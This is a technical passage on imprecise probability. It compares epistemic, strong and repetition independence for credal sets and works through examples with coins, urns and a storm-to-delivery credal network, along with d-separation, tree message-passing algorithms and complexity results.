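Only the ratios matter, so we can set a to 1 and divide by the total at the end. Then b and c each lie between 1 and 1.5, and d lies between the larger of the two and 1.5 times the smaller. If one of b and c is 1 and the other is 1.5, d must be 1.5. If both are 1, d can be anything from 1 to 1.5, and if both are 1.5, anything from 1.5 to 2.25. The region has six corners, which are the extreme points of the independent natural extension. Walley listed the same six for these coins in the 1991 book.

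| a : b : c : d | Heads-heads | Heads-tails | Tails-heads | Tails-tails | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 : 1 : 1.5 : 1.5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 1/2 |
| 1 : 1.5 : 1 : 1.5 | 1/5 | 3/10 | 1/5 | 3/10 | 1/2 |
| 1 : 1.5 : 1.5 : 2.25 | 4/25 | 6/25 | 6/25 | 9/25 | 13/25 |
| 1 : 1.5 : 1.5 : 1.5 | 2/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 5/11 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 1.5 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 5/9 |

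An expectation over a credal set reaches its minimum and maximum at extreme points, so the lower and upper probabilities of a match are 5/11 and 5/9, or about 0.455 and 0.556.

A joint distribution for two coins factorises exactly when ad = bc. This holds in the first four rows but not in the last two, where ad is 1.5 and bc is 2.25 in one row and 1 in the other. Both of these rows still satisfy all four conditions. In the row with 5/11, each coin's chance of heads is 0.4 if the other lands heads and 0.5 if it lands tails. In the row with 5/9, an example from the previous section, these two values are swapped. An agent that has judged only that its bounds stay at 0.4 and 0.5 has no reason to exclude either distribution.

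The lower bound of 5/11 also follows from bets alone. The agent pays up to 0.4 for a ticket on heads and up to 0.5 for a ticket on tails, for either coin, and seeing the other coin does not change these prices. Suppose it agrees to four purchases, each void unless its condition holds:

- five tickets on heads for Y, at 0.4 each, if X lands heads
- five tickets on heads for X, at 0.4 each, if Y lands heads
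- six tickets on tails for Y, at 0.5 each, if X lands tails
- six tickets on tails for X, at 0.5 each, if Y lands tails

If both coins land heads, each set of five tickets gains 5 × 0.6 = 3, for a total of 6. If both land tails, each set of six gains 6 × 0.5 = 3, also for a total of 6. If the coins differ, one set of five loses 2 and one set of six loses 3, for a total of 5. Winning 6 on a match and losing 5 otherwise is the same as buying eleven tickets on a match at 5/11 each, so the agent has in effect accepted that price. No other combination of such purchases can justify a higher price, because a ticket on a match is worth 5/11 under the distribution in the fifth row.

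De Cooman and Miranda (2012), in *Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles*, take the accepted bets as the basic description of belief and compare reasoning from them to logic. The accepted bets serve as premises, and any bet that can be built by adding and scaling them follows as a conclusion.

### Strong independence and repetition independence

Under strong independence, we only need to check the four products of extreme chances. If either coin is fair, the probability of a match is 0.5. If both have a 0.4 chance of heads, the probability is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. The bounds are therefore [0.50, 0.52], about a fifth as wide as those for epistemic independence.

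For the urns of the previous section the difference is smaller. Couso and colleagues calculate that the two balls have the same colour with probability between 0.32 and 0.68 under epistemic independence, and between 0.38 and 0.62 under strong independence. The coins differ from the urns in how narrow their ranges are. For a product distribution,

P(match) = 0.5 + 2(0.5 − p)(0.5 − q)

so near a fair coin the imprecision enters as a product of two small numbers. Mutual irrelevance lets each coin's chance shift with the other's result, and the effect of such a shift is proportional to its size. If better data narrowed both ranges to [0.49, 0.50], strong independence would give [0.5, 0.5002] and epistemic independence about [0.495, 0.505]. Precise components therefore do not make the choice of judgement unimportant. In this example, the choice comes to account for nearly all of the remaining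 imprecision.

Repetition independence requires both coins to share one unknown chance, so p = q. The bounds on a match are still [0.50, 0.52], as under strong independence, but the bounds on X landing heads and Y landing tails differ. Under strong independence, the probability of that event is p(1 − q), which ranges from 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. With p = q it becomes p(1 − p), which ranges only from 0.24 to 0.25.

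| Judgement | Coins match | X heads, Y tails |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown interaction | [0, 1] | [0, 0.50] |
| Random set independence | [0.41, 0.60] | [0.20, 0.30] |
| One-way irrelevance | [0.45, 0.56] | [0.20, 0.30] |
| Epistemic independence | [5/11, 5/9] | [0.20, 0.30] |
| Strong independence | [0.50, 0.52] | [0.20, 0.30] |
| Repetition independence | [0.50, 0.52] | [0.24, 0.25] |

The four middle rows agree on the second event because, as Couso and colleagues point out, these models give the same bounds to every event of the form "X is in A and Y is in B". The lower bound is the product of the two lower probabilities, and the upper bound is the product of the two upper probabilities. A modeller who needs only such conjunctions therefore does not have to choose among the four. The models give different bounds for events like a match, which compare one variable with the other.

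### The general formulas

Let L_X and L_Y be the lower expectations of the two components, and let f(x, y) be any quantity that depends on both variables. If X is irrelevant to Y, the irrelevant product gives f the lower expectation

L(f) = L_X(L_Y(f(X, ·)))

We first hold x fixed and take the lower expectation over Y, which gives a number for each x. We then take the lower expectation of those numbers over X. For a match, the inner step gives 0.4 if X lands heads and 0.5 if it lands tails. The outer step puts as much weight as possible on heads, which gives 0.45. The order of the steps matters in general, which a later section discusses.

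The strong product needs a search over pairs of distributions:

L(f) = min of Σ p(x) q(y) f(x, y), over all extreme points p of M_X and q of M_Y

De Cooman and colleagues prove that the extreme points of the strong product are exactly the products of the components' extreme points. If each component has finitely many extreme points, there are only finitely many products to search.

For the independent natural extension, they derive the formula

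L(f) = sup over g and h of min over (x, y) of { f(x, y) − [g(x, y) − L_X(g(·, y))] − [h(x, y) − L_Y(h(x, ·))] }

This generalizes the ticket argument. For each y, g(·, y) is a bet on X that the agent would buy at the price L_X(g(·, y)) if Y turned out to be y, and h is the same with X and Y swapped. The terms in square brackets are the agent's net gains from these bets. Subtracting these gains from f leaves a remainder, and the best g and h make its smallest value as large as possible. With the tickets above, divided by eleven, the expression in braces equals 5/11 for all four results. In practice, a linear program finds g and h. The irrelevant and strong products are simpler to calculate.

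De Cooman and colleagues show that the independent natural extension and the strong product coincide whenever one component is a single distribution. If X's chance of heads is known to be 0.45, it must stay at 0.45 whatever Y shows, so every member of the joint set factorises and the bounds on a match are [0.50, 0.51]. The two models also coincide when the agent knows only which values one variable can take. The choice between them therefore matters only when the agent has partial knowledge of both components.

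### What the algebra lets a modeller do

*Marginalisation* means that one can recover each component unchanged from the joint model. All six models in the table above have this property. De Cooman and colleagues prove that it also holds for any group of components under the strong product and the independent natural extension. Adding a module then never changes what the agent believes about the existing ones, and the agent can answer a question about two modules without using a third.

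*Associativity* means that the grouping makes no difference. Joining a third coin, Z, to the finished model of X and Y gives the same result as joining all three at once. The strong product and the independent natural extension are both associative, and so is the irrelevant product if the order of the variables stays fixed. Repetition independence does not work this way, because whoever adds a third toss must know that it has the same unknown chance as the first two.

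Associativity is easy to lose. A modeller who cannot decide between strong and epistemic independence might average the lower expectations the two give. De Cooman and colleagues examine this compromise for three coins with our bounds. Learning how any of the coins landed still leaves the bounds on each remaining coin unchanged, but Z is no longer irrelevant to X and Y taken together. The lower probability that X and Y match is 21/44, or about 0.477, before Z is observed, and it falls to about 0.475 afterwards, whether Z lands heads or tails.

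*Factorisation* replaces the product rule. If g(X) is never negative, then

L(g(X)h(Y)) = L_X(g) · L_Y(h) if L_Y(h) ≥ 0, and U_X(g) · L_Y(h) if L_Y(h) ≤ 0

where U_X is the upper expectation. The second case uses it because a larger multiplier makes an expected loss worse. The strong product and the independent natural extension satisfy this rule and its mirror image with X and Y exchanged, so a modeller can put one question to each module and multiply the answers.

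The irrelevant product satisfies the rule in one direction only. Suppose a bet wins 1 if X lands tails and loses 1 if X lands heads, but is void unless Y lands heads. Without the condition on Y, the bet's lower expectation is 0, so factorisation would also give 0 with the condition. If X is irrelevant to Y but Y is not irrelevant to X, the nested formula gives −0.05.

The requirement that g is never negative also matters. If each coin scores +1 for tails and −1 for heads, each score has an expectation in [0, 0.2], and the product of the scores is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Multiplying the intervals gives [0, 0.04], which is correct for the strong product, but the independent natural extension gives [−1/11, 1/9]. Under epistemic independence, a modeller cannot just multiply the modules' intervals when both quantities can be positive or negative.

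*External additivity* means that L(f(X) + h(Y)) = L_X(f) + L_Y(h). Tickets on different coins satisfy it, unlike the tickets on heads and tails of the same coin in the first section. One ticket on heads for X and one on tails for Y have a joint lower expectation of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Additivity holds even under unknown interaction, because the expectation of a sum does not depend on how its terms are linked. But it fails under repetition independence, where the two tickets are together worth exactly p + (1 − p) = 1. Adding up worst-case costs across modules loses no precision as long as one module's worst case does not rule out another's.

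### Why factorisation leads back to mutual irrelevance

Factorisation generalises equation 1 of the first section, and mutual irrelevance generalises equations 2 and 3. For credal sets these requirements differ, but the least committal joint model is the same for both.

To see why, let I_x be the quantity that equals 1 if X = x and 0 otherwise. The value x leaves the agent's price for h(Y) unchanged if

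L(I_x · [h − L(h)]) = 0

The left side describes buying h at its usual price, with the deal void unless X = x. A value of zero means that the usual price is still the agent's highest acceptable price after learning x, provided x has positive lower probability. If the joint model factorises, we can replace h − L(h) by its lower expectation, which is zero, because I_x is never negative. The condition therefore holds. The same argument works with X and Y exchanged.

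Every factorising model therefore satisfies mutual irrelevance. The independent natural extension is the largest joint model that does, so it contains every factorising model with the same components. It also factorises, which makes it the largest factorising model. De Cooman and colleagues prove the same for *strong factorisation*, in which g and h may each depend on a group of variables. A programmer can therefore build a multiplication rule into an algorithm and know that the results respect the expert's judgements of irrelevance and add nothing to them.

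The reverse implication fails. Suppose the agent knows nothing about either coin's chance of heads, so that both ranges are [0, 1], and take the joint model containing every distribution under which the coins always match. De Cooman and colleagues show that this model counts as an independent product under their definition. Heads on X has a lower probability of zero, and coherence barely constrains what an agent may believe after such an event, so the agent can keep the range [0, 1] for Y without contradiction. Yet coins that always match are plainly not independent in the ordinary sense. Factorisation rules this model out, and De Cooman and colleagues suggest requiring it as well.

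### Wider bounds and false bounds

Each joint credal set in the table of judgements contains the one in the row below it, so the bounds on any quantity can only narrow or stay the same as one moves down. (Cozman's review states that epistemic independence implies Kuznetsov independence, which in turn implies strong independence. This appears to be a slip, since the coin scores show that epistemic independence does not imply Kuznetsov independence.)

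This order matters when the modeller misjudges the link. Suppose that X is fair, and that Y has a chance of heads of 0.4 after heads on X and 0.5 after tails. The coins then match with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. This value lies within the bounds from one-way irrelevance, but under strong independence the probability is at least 0.5. An agent that relies on strong independence will therefore pay 0.5 for a ticket worth 0.45, and lose 0.05 per ticket on average. Even epistemic independence excludes the true value by a small margin, because Y is informative about X here.

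Checking each component separately does not expose the error, because X lands heads half the time and Y lands heads 45 percent of the time, and both frequencies are within [0.4, 0.5]. Detecting the link requires records of the two coins together.

Too weak a judgement instead makes an agent turn down good bets. If the coins really are unconnected, a ticket on a match is worth at least 0.5, and an agent that assumes strong independence will buy it at 0.48. An agent that assumes only epistemic independence will pay at most 5/11 (about 0.455), so it will not buy the ticket. But it does not accept bets that lose on average, provided its components are correct.

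De Cooman and colleagues prove that widening a component never narrows the independent natural extension. It is therefore safe to round a range outwards, or to replace a complicated credal set with a simpler one that contains it.

### Variables with infinitely many values

The results so far assume that each variable has finitely many possible values. A delivery delay measured on a continuous scale has infinitely many, which causes problems for the independent natural extension.

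The difficulty comes from *conglomerability*, the principle that an agent must accept a bet outright if it would accept the bet whatever value of some variable it learned. If the variable has finitely many values, the principle follows from adding up the conditional bets. Infinitely many values would require an infinite sum, so conglomerability becomes a separate demand. Walley's theory of coherence includes it, whereas Peter Williams's earlier version, from 1975, allows only finite combinations of bets.

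Miranda, Zaffalon and de Cooman (2011), in *Conglomerable Natural Extension*, showed that Walley's way of imposing the principle does not always produce the weakest model that satisfies it. It does for nested lower expectations like those of the irrelevant product. In 2015 Miranda and Zaffalon found a more serious problem for mutual irrelevance, where an independent natural extension may not exist under Walley's conditions.

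De Bock (2017), in *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces*, restores it by using Williams's version of coherence. The construction follows the ticket argument. It starts with every bet on Y that the agent accepts, called off unless X falls in some chosen event, and with the same kind of bets with the roles of X and Y swapped. It then adds all bets that can gain and never lose, and forms all finite combinations. De Bock proves that the result is always a coherent joint model, and the least committal one.

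The model depends on which events the agent may learn about. A modeller can require irrelevance only for exact values, such as a delay of exactly 12.5 minutes, or for every event, including a delay of less than ten minutes. For finite variables the two options are equivalent, because every event is a finite union of values. For infinite variables the first is much weaker. Miranda and Zaffalon had considered combining the first option with Williams's coherence and judged the resulting model too weak. De Bock shows that external additivity holds under both options, but that factorisation holds in full only under the second. Under the first, it can fail even for a multiplier as simple as "1 if the delay is under ten minutes, 0 otherwise". De Bock therefore recommends requiring irrelevance for every event.

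This repair gives up conglomerability, so an agent may accept a bet given each of infinitely many possible delays and still decline it before learning the delay. This loss seems minor for an agent that has to run on a computer, and de Cooman and Miranda remark that most inference systems one could implement in AI are finitary. De Bock proved the results for two variables and bounded quantities, and expected the extension to any finite number of variables to be straightforward.

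## Joining many components in a network

Replacing each number in the first section's storm, road and delivery tables with a range turns that Bayesian network into a *credal network*, a directed graph without cycles in which each variable has a credal set for every combination of its parents' values. Suppose the available records support these ranges:

| Event | Condition | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | none | [0.1, 0.3] |
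| Road blocked | storm | [0.4, 0.6] |
| Road blocked | no storm | [0.05, 0.15] |
| Delivery late | road blocked | [0.7, 0.9] |
| Delivery late | road clear | [0.1, 0.3] |

The modeller still has to decide whether the unknown chances in different rows can vary freely, and what the absence of an arrow from the storm to the delivery means.

### Separate rows and linked rows

In a *separately specified* network, any distribution from one row can be combined with any distribution from another. Rocha and Cozman (2002) built the theory and algorithms in *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* on this case, and most later work also assumes it.

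The assumption does not always fit. Suppose the delivery is replaced by a roadside sensor that reports whether the road is blocked and errs with a fixed chance between 0.1 and 0.3, whatever the state of the road. The sensor's two rows have the same ranges as the delivery's, but a single unknown error rate determines both. The probability that the sensor reports a blocked road lies in [0.168, 0.414] with one error rate, and in [0.151, 0.471] if the rows vary freely. Treating linked rows as separate therefore gives valid but unnecessarily wide bounds. Rows in different tables can also be linked, as the next section discusses. In the storm network, we treat all five rows as separate.

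### Two meanings for a missing arrow

The *strong extension* applies strong independence to the whole graph. Choose one distribution from every row, multiply them as in a Bayesian network, and include all mixtures of the results:

M = convex hull of {p(x₁ | parents of X₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of Xₙ)}

Each factor comes from its local credal set. Five rows with two extreme values each give 2⁵ = 32 extreme points, each an ordinary Bayesian network. De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, would drop the mixtures of these networks, as complete independence does. This leaves lower and upper expectations unchanged, so the same algorithms work with or without the mixtures.

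The *irrelevant natural extension* uses epistemic irrelevance instead. Call a variable's *descendants* all the variables that one can reach from it by following arrows. Once the agent knows a variable's parents, learning its other non-descendants must leave the bounds on it unchanged. The largest joint model that meets this condition contains every distribution p for which

p(xᵢ | all non-descendants of Xᵢ) is in the local credal set for the parents' values

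A delivery on a blocked road may then be late with probability 0.9 after a storm and 0.7 without one. The agent knows only that both values lie in [0.7, 0.9]. The delivery involves four free choices instead of two, and the model has 2⁷ = 128 extreme points. If we also require each variable to be irrelevant to its non-descendants once its parents are known, we get the *independent natural extension* of the network.

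The strong and irrelevant extensions give the same bounds for predictions in the direction of the arrows. To find the upper probability of a late delivery, we start at the end of the chain, where it is 0.9 if the road is blocked and 0.3 if it is clear. The upper probability is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 after a storm and 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.39 without one. With the highest probability of a storm, 0.3, the overall upper bound is 0.3 × 0.66 + 0.7 × 0.39 = 0.471. The same steps with the opposite extremes give a lower bound of 0.151. For each bound, the extreme choice of delivery probabilities is the same with or without a storm, so the extra freedom of the irrelevant extension does not change the result.

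The strong and irrelevant extensions disagree when the agent reasons from effect to cause. If the delivery is late, the probability that there was a storm is in [0.124, 0.640] under the strong extension and [0.088, 0.685] under the irrelevant extension. A storm is most probable if late deliveries are common after storms and rare otherwise, and under irrelevance the delivery's rows can vary with the weather to produce this pattern.

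Such a gap can change whether an agent accepts a bet. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, give an example with four yes-or-no variables in which the agent observes one and bets on another. The lower probability of winning is 4/7 under strong independence and 13/28 under irrelevance. At even odds, the agent therefore accepts the bet under strong independence but has no reason to accept it under irrelevance.

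### Rules for reading independence off a graph

People usually read the independences in a Bayesian network off its graph, rather than computing them from the joint distribution. They use a test called *d-separation*, which checks every path between two variables. A known variable closes a path if the arrows pass through it, as the road does in storm → road → delivery, or if both arrows point away from it, as when one road delays two couriers. If two arrows point into the same variable, as when a storm and an accident can each block the road, the path stays closed until the agent learns something about that variable or its descendants. If every path is closed, the two variables are independent given what the agent knows.

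The graph itself supplies only one judgement per variable, and d-separation derives all the others. The derivations use the *graphoid properties*. Each can also carry a further condition, "given Z", throughout:

- *Symmetry*: if X is irrelevant to Y, then Y is irrelevant to X.
- *Decomposition*: if X is irrelevant to Y and W together, it is irrelevant to Y alone.
- *Weak union*: if X is irrelevant to Y and W together, it is irrelevant to W once the agent knows Y.
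- *Contraction*: if X is irrelevant to Y, and irrelevant to W once the agent knows Y, then it is irrelevant to Y and W together.
- *Intersection*: if X is irrelevant to Y once the agent knows W, and irrelevant to W once the agent knows Y, then it is irrelevant to Y and W together.

A single distribution satisfies all five as long as every combination of values has positive probability.

Suppose a customer may complain about a late delivery, so that the chain becomes storm → road → delivery → complaint. The graph then encodes the judgements that the storm is irrelevant to the delivery given the road, and that the storm and the road are irrelevant to the complaint given the delivery. By weak union, the second judgement implies that the storm is irrelevant to the complaint given both the road and the delivery. Contraction combines this with the first judgement to show that, given the road, the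 storm is irrelevant to the delivery and the complaint together. Decomposition then drops the delivery, so an agent that can see the road does not need the weather report to predict a complaint.

This derivation can fail for credal sets. Epistemic irrelevance can violate symmetry, contraction and intersection, and epistemic independence can still violate contraction and intersection.

### Three coins that break contraction and intersection

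One example covers both properties. Coin X has a chance of heads of 0.4 or 0.6. Coin Y is fair. Coin W has a chance of heads of 0.4 after one result of Y and 0.6 after the other, but the agent does not know which result goes with which chance. If X is independent of the other two, there are four possible joint distributions. In a fifth distribution, X and Y are fair and independent, and W has a chance of heads of 0.6 if X lands heads and 0.4 if X lands tails, regardless of Y. The agent's credal set is the convex hull of these five distributions.

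X and Y are epistemically independent. Y is fair whatever X shows, and the bounds on X are [0.4, 0.6] whatever Y shows.

Given Y, X and W are also epistemically independent. Once the agent knows Y, its range for the chance of heads on W is [0.4, 0.6], and learning X leaves this range unchanged. Under the fifth distribution, heads on W raises the chance of heads on X to 0.6 and tails lowers it to 0.4, but both values were already in the range for X, so learning W leaves that range unchanged too.

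By contraction, X should therefore be irrelevant to Y and W together, and so to W alone. But X is relevant to W. Before the agent observes X, all five distributions give W a chance of heads of exactly 0.5. In the fifth, this is the average of 0.6 if X lands heads and 0.4 if X lands tails. Observing X therefore widens the agent's probability for W from exactly 0.5 to the range [0.5, 0.6] after heads or [0.4, 0.5] after tails.

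The same set violates intersection, even though every probability is positive. Given W, the range for Y is [0.4, 0.6] whether or not X is known, and the range for X is [0.4, 0.6] whether or not Y is known. All the premises of intersection therefore hold, but its conclusion is false.

The problem arises because the bounds do not capture a link between W's two chances, the one after heads on Y and the one after tails on Y. In the first four distributions, these chances always add up to 1. The fifth distribution breaks this link, but the premises of contraction are unaffected because they concern each chance separately.

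### When d-separation fails

Cozman (2000), in *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*, found the same failure in a network. The graph is a chain of four yes-or-no variables, W → X → Y → Z, with these ranges for "yes":

| Variable | If the parent is yes | If the parent is no |
|---|---|---|
| W (no parent) | [0.2, 0.3] | [0.2, 0.3] |
| X | [0.1, 0.2] | [0.8, 0.9] |
| Y | [0.4, 0.5] | [0.5, 0.6] |
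| Z | [0.7, 0.8] | [0.1, 0.2] |

A group of experts starts from the extreme points of the strong extension but keeps only those in which Z's two chances are either 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.8 and 0.1. This leaves 64 distributions. The experts then add one more, which falls within all the ranges and preserves the epistemic independences that the graph requires.

In this chain, X separates W from Z. If the agent knows only that X is yes, the lower probability that Z is yes is 8501/22707, or about 0.374. If it also learns that W is yes, the lower probability rises to 19/50, or 0.38. W is therefore relevant to Z, even though d-separation implies that it is irrelevant. Given that X is yes, the 64 original distributions all put the probability that Z is yes at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38 or higher. The added distribution puts it lower because, when X is yes and W is no, it gives Z chances of about 0.71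 and 0.14, which breaks the link between the rows.

The effect is small, but it removes the guarantee. An agent that skips W because the graph shows W to be irrelevant may get the wrong bounds, and it could not detect the error from the local tables.

One option is to require contraction, which Cozman shows restores d-separation when combined with the independence judgements in the graph. Cozman finds this condition convoluted and prefers the network version of the lasting independence described earlier. It requires each variable, given its parents, to stay epistemically independent of its other non-descendants however the agent's beliefs about those non-descendants change. With convex local credal sets, the largest model that satisfies this requirement is the strong extension. In the strong extension, every d-separation implies both strong and epistemic independence if all combinations of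 values have positive probability.

A modeller would normally use the largest set that fits the graph, the independent natural extension, and the experts' set is smaller. Cozman left open whether d-separation holds in the independent natural extension. *Computing Lower and Upper Expectations under Epistemic Independence* (De Campos and Cozman, 2005) proves that a known variable in a chain separates everything before it from everything after it, provided every event on which the agent conditions has a positive lower probability. De Campos and Cozman expected that a proof for all graphs would need a substantially new approach. *D-separation for the strong extension and the main natural extension* (Bronevich and Rozenberg, 2025) proves that d-separation holds for the two constructions in its title. Neither result is stated for the independent natural extension on arbitrary graphs, so the general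 question is best treated as open.

### Arrows that carry meaning

For the irrelevant natural extension, De Bock reports that a directional version of the test, *AD-separation*, guarantees epistemic irrelevance. The graphoid properties other than symmetry hold again.

Without symmetry, the direction of the arrows affects the probability ranges. If the agent sees that the road is blocked, its range for a storm is [0.229, 0.837]. In a Bayesian network, learning about the delivery would not then change the probability of a storm, because the road separates the two. Under irrelevance, learning that the delivery was late widens the range to [0.187, 0.869], and learning that it was punctual widens it to [0.090, 0.939], which is another case of dilation. Given the road, the storm is irrelevant to the delivery, but not vice versa.

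If we reverse both arrows, so that the delivery points to the road and the road to the storm, we get the opposite judgement. In a Bayesian network we cannot distinguish these two graphs, because they are *Markov-equivalent*, meaning that they encode the same independences.

De Bock considers the asymmetry of epistemic irrelevance an advantage. In De Bock's example, smoking may cause lung cancer, which may cause a positive test. Most people would draw the arrows in that order and feel that reversing them changes the meaning. Networks under epistemic irrelevance match this intuition without a separate theory of causation.

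This argument is good when a person draws the arrows with this reading in mind. It is weaker for a graph an algorithm has learned by testing data for independence, because such tests cannot distinguish Markov-equivalent graphs. An arbitrary choice of arrow direction, which is harmless in a Bayesian network, would then change the agent's bounds.

### How quickly the extreme points multiply

Cozman's chain has seven rows, so its strong extension has 2⁷ = 128 extreme points. Under one-way irrelevance, each variable has a separate choice for every combination of earlier values, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 extreme points. Cozman counts more than six million extreme points for the independent natural extension. This set is smaller than the one under one-way irrelevance, but its additional conditions create many new extreme points.

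For the irrelevant natural extension, one can compute a lower expectation without listing the corners by solving a linear program. However, the program needs an unknown for every combination of values, so twenty yes-or-no variables would require more than a million unknowns.

Epistemic independence in both directions is harder still, because its constraints contain products of unknowns. De Campos and Cozman illustrate this with a puzzle about three events, two of them independent. The bounds on the third event's probability are [0.3, 0.79] under strong independence, [0.3, 0.85] under epistemic independence and [0.3, 1] with no independence judgement. Computing the 0.85 bound took about 300 constraints. An earlier method, which built the whole credal set, could not handle more than four variables in practice. Their new method needed 152 constraints with products for a chain of five variables,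 and they expected it to handle sparse networks of about ten to twelve. Computers have improved since 2005, but each yes-or-no variable added to a chain still more than doubles the work.

### Passing messages up a tree

One-way irrelevance is much easier to compute with on a tree, where each variable has at most one parent. De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets*, found an exact algorithm for trees whose running time grows linearly with the number of variables. The algorithm works inwards from the leaves, passing a short summary of the evidence below each variable to its parent, without building the joint credal set.

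Suppose two couriers use the same road, and each courier's delivery has the same table as the delivery in the storm network. Both couriers are late, and the agent wants to find the lower probability of a storm.

1. Each courier passes up the lower and upper probability of being late for each state of the road. This gives [0.7, 0.9] for a blocked road and [0.1, 0.3] for a clear one.
2. The algorithm multiplies the messages that meet at the road. Both couriers are late with probability in [0.49, 0.81] if the road is blocked and in [0.01, 0.09] if it is clear.
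3. It averages these numbers over the state of the road, choosing the worst case separately for each kind of weather. After a storm, the lower value is 0.4 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.202 and the upper value is 0.522. Without a storm, the values are 0.034 and 0.198.
4. At the storm, the algorithm looks for the highest price μ that the agent would pay for a ticket on a storm, with the deal void unless both couriers are late. A storm gains the agent 1 − μ, and no storm loses it μ. A cautious agent weights the gain by the lower message, 0.202, and the loss by the upper message, 0.198. With the chance of a storm at 0.1, the deal is worth 0.1 × 0.202 × (1 − μ) − 0.9 × 0.198 × μ, which is zero when μ is about 0.102.

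The lower probability of a storm is therefore about 0.102. The same procedure with the extremes exchanged gives an upper probability of about 0.868.

Step 2 depends on the factorisation property of the independent natural extension. The branches of a tree are epistemically independent given their parent, so the algorithm can multiply their lower probabilities together, and likewise their upper probabilities. Step 3 applies the nested formula of the irrelevant product.

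If the agent asks about a variable further down, such as the road, the algorithm carries the weighted gains and losses up to the root. At each branching point, it multiplies gains by the lower messages from the other branches and losses by their upper messages. It then tries different prices until the value at the root is zero.

The form of the messages matters as much as the speed for a modular world model, because a component with many variables of its own affects the rest of the tree only through two numbers for each value of its parent. Its owner can rebuild it internally, and the other components need only the new message. De Cooman and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, the updated beliefs cannot conflict with the local tables or with one another. They tested the algorithm on handwriting recognition, with encouraging results.

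### Why the same tree is hard under strong independence

The algorithm may use one chance of lateness when it weights the gain and another when it weights the loss. Under the strong extension, each row must keep a single value throughout the calculation. A value that is best for one part may be worst for another, so a program may have to try the combinations of values.

Mauá and colleagues showed that a general shortcut is unlikely by encoding the *partition problem*, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. This problem is *NP-hard*, so no known method solves every case in time bounded by a power of the input's size.

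The tree has a root with three equally likely values, a, b and c, and one branch for each number on the list. Each branch ends in an observed leaf with imprecise rows. Only two settings of those rows matter for the bound. One makes the evidence count against a, by a factor that depends on the number, and the other makes it count against b by the same factor. The evidence for c is the same either way. Choosing a setting for every leaf therefore sorts the numbers into two groups.

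The likelihoods of a and b have the same product however the numbers are split into two groups, so their sum is smallest when the two likelihoods are equal, which happens exactly when the groups balance. The upper probability of c is therefore highest if an even split exists, and a program that computes this bound also solves the partition problem. Under epistemic irrelevance, the leaves could count against a when the root is a and against b when the root is b. Both likelihoods could then be small together, so computing the bound would not require solving the partition problem.

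### The wider complexity results

A *polytree* allows a variable to have several parents, but has at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Irrelevance loses its advantage on polytrees. Mauá and colleagues consider networks in which the agent knows nothing about the variables without parents and has exact probabilities for all the others. With no evidence, the expectation of a variable with parents is then a weighted average over the possible settings of the unknown variables. A single setting gives the minimum, and both independence concepts allow it. The two extensions therefore give the same bounds, and computing them is equally hard. Strong extensions of any credal network can be rewritten in this form by adding variables that represent the unknown choices, so the hardness results for strong extensions also apply to irrelevance on general graphs.

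Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2014) extended these results in *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* and showed that the results do not depend on events of probability zero. They also proved that inference in trees is hard under strong independence even if only one variable has three values and the rest have two. In the table, "fast" means that the running time is at most a power of the network's size.

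| Graph and query | Strong extension | Irrelevant natural extension |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, no evidence | Fast, same bounds | Fast, same bounds |
| Tree, with evidence | NP-hard, but fast if all variables have two values | Fast |
| Polytree, all variables with two values | Fast | No fast method known in 2013 |
| Polytree, variables with up to three values | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any graph | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

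The entries for binary variables are based on the 2U algorithm, which Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published in 1998. It passes intervals between neighbours, much as the tree algorithm does.

The class in the last row combines two kinds of difficulty. Even in a Bayesian network, finding a probability can require adding up an enormous number of cases, which is a PP-complete problem. Inference in a strong extension also requires a search over all the Bayesian networks in the set, with one such sum for each. According to Cozman and Mauá's *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks*, this makes inference NP^PP-complete.

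On polytrees in general, no fast approximation algorithm can guarantee a maximum error under strong independence unless P equals NP. But if the number of values per variable and the graph's *treewidth*, a measure of how far it is from a tree, are limited to fixed maximums, a known method reaches any chosen accuracy in reasonable time. Mauá and colleagues called this the only known positive result of its kind.

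The literature has since remained divided by independence concept. The survey *Thirty years of credal networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2020) covers strong independence. SIPTA, the field's learned society, recommends it alongside De Bock's paper on irrelevance in *30 Years of Credal Networks*.

Recent work has tried representations that take less computation and more general graphs. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025) replaces the credal sets in a chain with belief functions, the lower probabilities that come from mass functions. Exact bounds are easy to compute on these chains, so the approximate bounds can be compared with them. Even after improvements, the approximate intervals were often too wide to be practical outside specific settings, so the method is unlikely to work well on denser graphs.

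*Dealing with cycles in graph-based probabilistic models* (Cozman, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) allows components to influence one another in a loop, as when traffic delays repairs and slow repairs worsen traffic. The calculations lead to optimization problems that multiply unknowns together, like those for epistemic independence, so allowing loops probably takes a lot of computation.

### Matching the choice to the graph and the query

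For predictions along the arrows of a tree with no evidence, the modeller can postpone choosing between strong independence and irrelevance, since both give the same bounds with little computation. The two also agree when the agent classifies something from several features that depend only on its class, a structure called *naive Bayes*.

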